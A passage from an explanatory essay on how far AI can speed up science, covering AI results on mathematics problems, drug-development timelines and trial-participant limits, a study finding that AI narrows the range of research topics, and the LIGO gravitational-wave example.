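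These results show that more capacity can solve old problems. They are weaker evidence that it opens new ones, because Erdős and others had asked many of the questions decades earlier. Some of the other questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suggested that the model had posed them itself. That would be better evidence that more capacity opens new problems, but OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about it.

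A solution can also raise new questions. On October 26, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. If the disproof is correct, researchers have reason to look for faster methods they had thought impossible.

### One drug's timetable

A drug's path is much less flexible. Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, then look for a molecule that acts on it and improve that molecule. After tests in animals come three phases of trials in people. Phase I mainly tests safety, phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and phase III tests it on a larger group. Paul, Mytelka and colleagues (2010), in *How to improve R&D productivity*, give typical durations and success rates:

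| Stage | Years | Drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and improving a molecule | 4.5 | 51% |
| Animal and laboratory safety tests | 1 | 69% |
| Phase I | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase II | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase III | 2.5 | 70% |
| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 | 91% |
| Total | 13.5 | |

If AI found a finished molecule instantly, developing the drug would still take 9 years, a speedup of 1.5. Making the animal tests instant as well would leave 8 years, a speedup of 1.7. These figures are averages from 2010 and vary widely between diseases, but instant discovery would give a much larger speedup only if discovery took up far more of the total time.

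Some of the remaining time is serial. A trial that measures how patients are doing after a year of treatment has to last at least a year. Other trials run until a certain number of patients have fallen ill, and a larger group reaches that number sooner. If 1% of patients have a heart attack each year and the trial needs 300 heart attacks, it could follow 10,000 patients for three years or 30,000 for one.

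Developers can also overlap the phases if they accept the risk of paying for work that an early failure would make useless. Pfizer and BioNTech did this with their Covid-19 vaccine, which US regulators authorised in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Polack, Thomas and colleagues (2020) report in *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* that the main trial enrolled about 43,500 people and based its result on 170 cases of the disease. Covid was spreading so fast that those cases appeared within months. A trial of a drug for a rare or slow disease couldn't reach a result that quickly, however much money the developer had.

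### More candidates, the same wait

Faster discovery can still increase the number of new drugs each year, even if they don't arrive sooner. At the success rates in the table, about 8.6 drugs have to enter phase I for one to reach the market, so an industry that starts trials of 86 candidates a year gets about 10 new drugs a year. If AI doubles the number of candidates, the industry eventually gets about 20 a year. Each drug still spends 8 years in trials and review, so the extra ones take at least that long to arrive.

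This works only while there are enough hospitals, trial staff and patients. Suppose each candidate needs 50 people in phase I, 200 in phase II and 2,000 in phase III. The original 86 candidates then need about 45,000 people a year, and 172 need about 90,000. If developers can recruit only 60,000, output cannot rise above about 13 new drugs a year. Further candidates wait in a queue, so each drug takes longer to develop.

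Better drug candidates might ease this limit. Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted trials of molecules from companies that specialise in AI. In phase I, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is close to the usual rate, but the sample is too small to conclude much.

If those rates held, 86 candidates would yield about 19 drugs a year instead of 10. Testing them would take about 80,000 trial participants, because more candidates would reach phase III, where most of the patients are. With only 60,000 participants available, the industry would get about 14 drugs, hardly more than the 13 it could get by starting more candidates. To greatly reduce the number of patients needed, AI would have to predict which drugs will fail in phase III.

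The evidence from individual drugs is encouraging but limited. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, report a phase II trial of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped find both the drug and its target. Over 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while the 17 on a placebo lost an average of 20. The groups were small, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that develops over years.

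Takeda reported in December 2025 that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, had succeeded in phase III. Its discoverers relied heavily on physics-based computer simulation, so whether it counts as an AI-discovered drug is debatable. The drug had to go through the same three phases of clinical trials as any other drug.

### More papers on a narrower range of topics

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, looked beyond mathematics and drug development for a general pattern in 41.3 million papers from the natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI in the research. Against experts' labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1. Both wrongly flagged papers and missed papers lower this score.

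Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. But papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and later papers that built on them engaged with one another 22% less. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards questions that already have plenty of data.

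The threefold difference in output probably overstates how much AI increases a scientist's productivity. The tools were not assigned at random, and early adopters may already have been more productive or worked in better-funded laboratories.

The narrowing is harder to interpret. Hao and colleagues represent each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and compare how far samples of papers spread out. This measures the variety within a given number of papers. If AI lets scientists write more papers, their total output could cover at least as many topics as before, even though a typical sample is less varied. The difference of 4.63% is also small compared with the difference in output. The narrowing is some evidence that people use extra capacity on established topics first, but it doesn't show that scientists as a whole study fewer questions than they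 would have without AI.

The study also covers decades when "using AI" mostly meant applying machine learning to data, so it can't show what AI agents that choose their own questions would do. It leaves out mathematics, where a shortage of data is less of an obstacle.

A common reply is that new instruments have opened whole fields, such as gravitational-wave astronomy, and that AI may be another such instrument. In September 2015, the two LIGO detectors in the United States recorded a tiny stretching of space from two black holes that had merged more than a billion light years away. *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott et al., 2016) describes this as the first direct detection of gravitational waves and the first observation of two black holes merging. Astronomers have since recorded many more mergers and can study how often black holes collide and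 how heavy they are, which they had no way to measure before.

LIGO opened this field by detecting a kind of signal that no number of telescopes could have detected. Its first version searched for years without finding anything, and LIGO succeeded only after engineers made the detectors more sensitive. The example is therefore a better argument for AI that can do something new than for more copies of AI that does what researchers already do.
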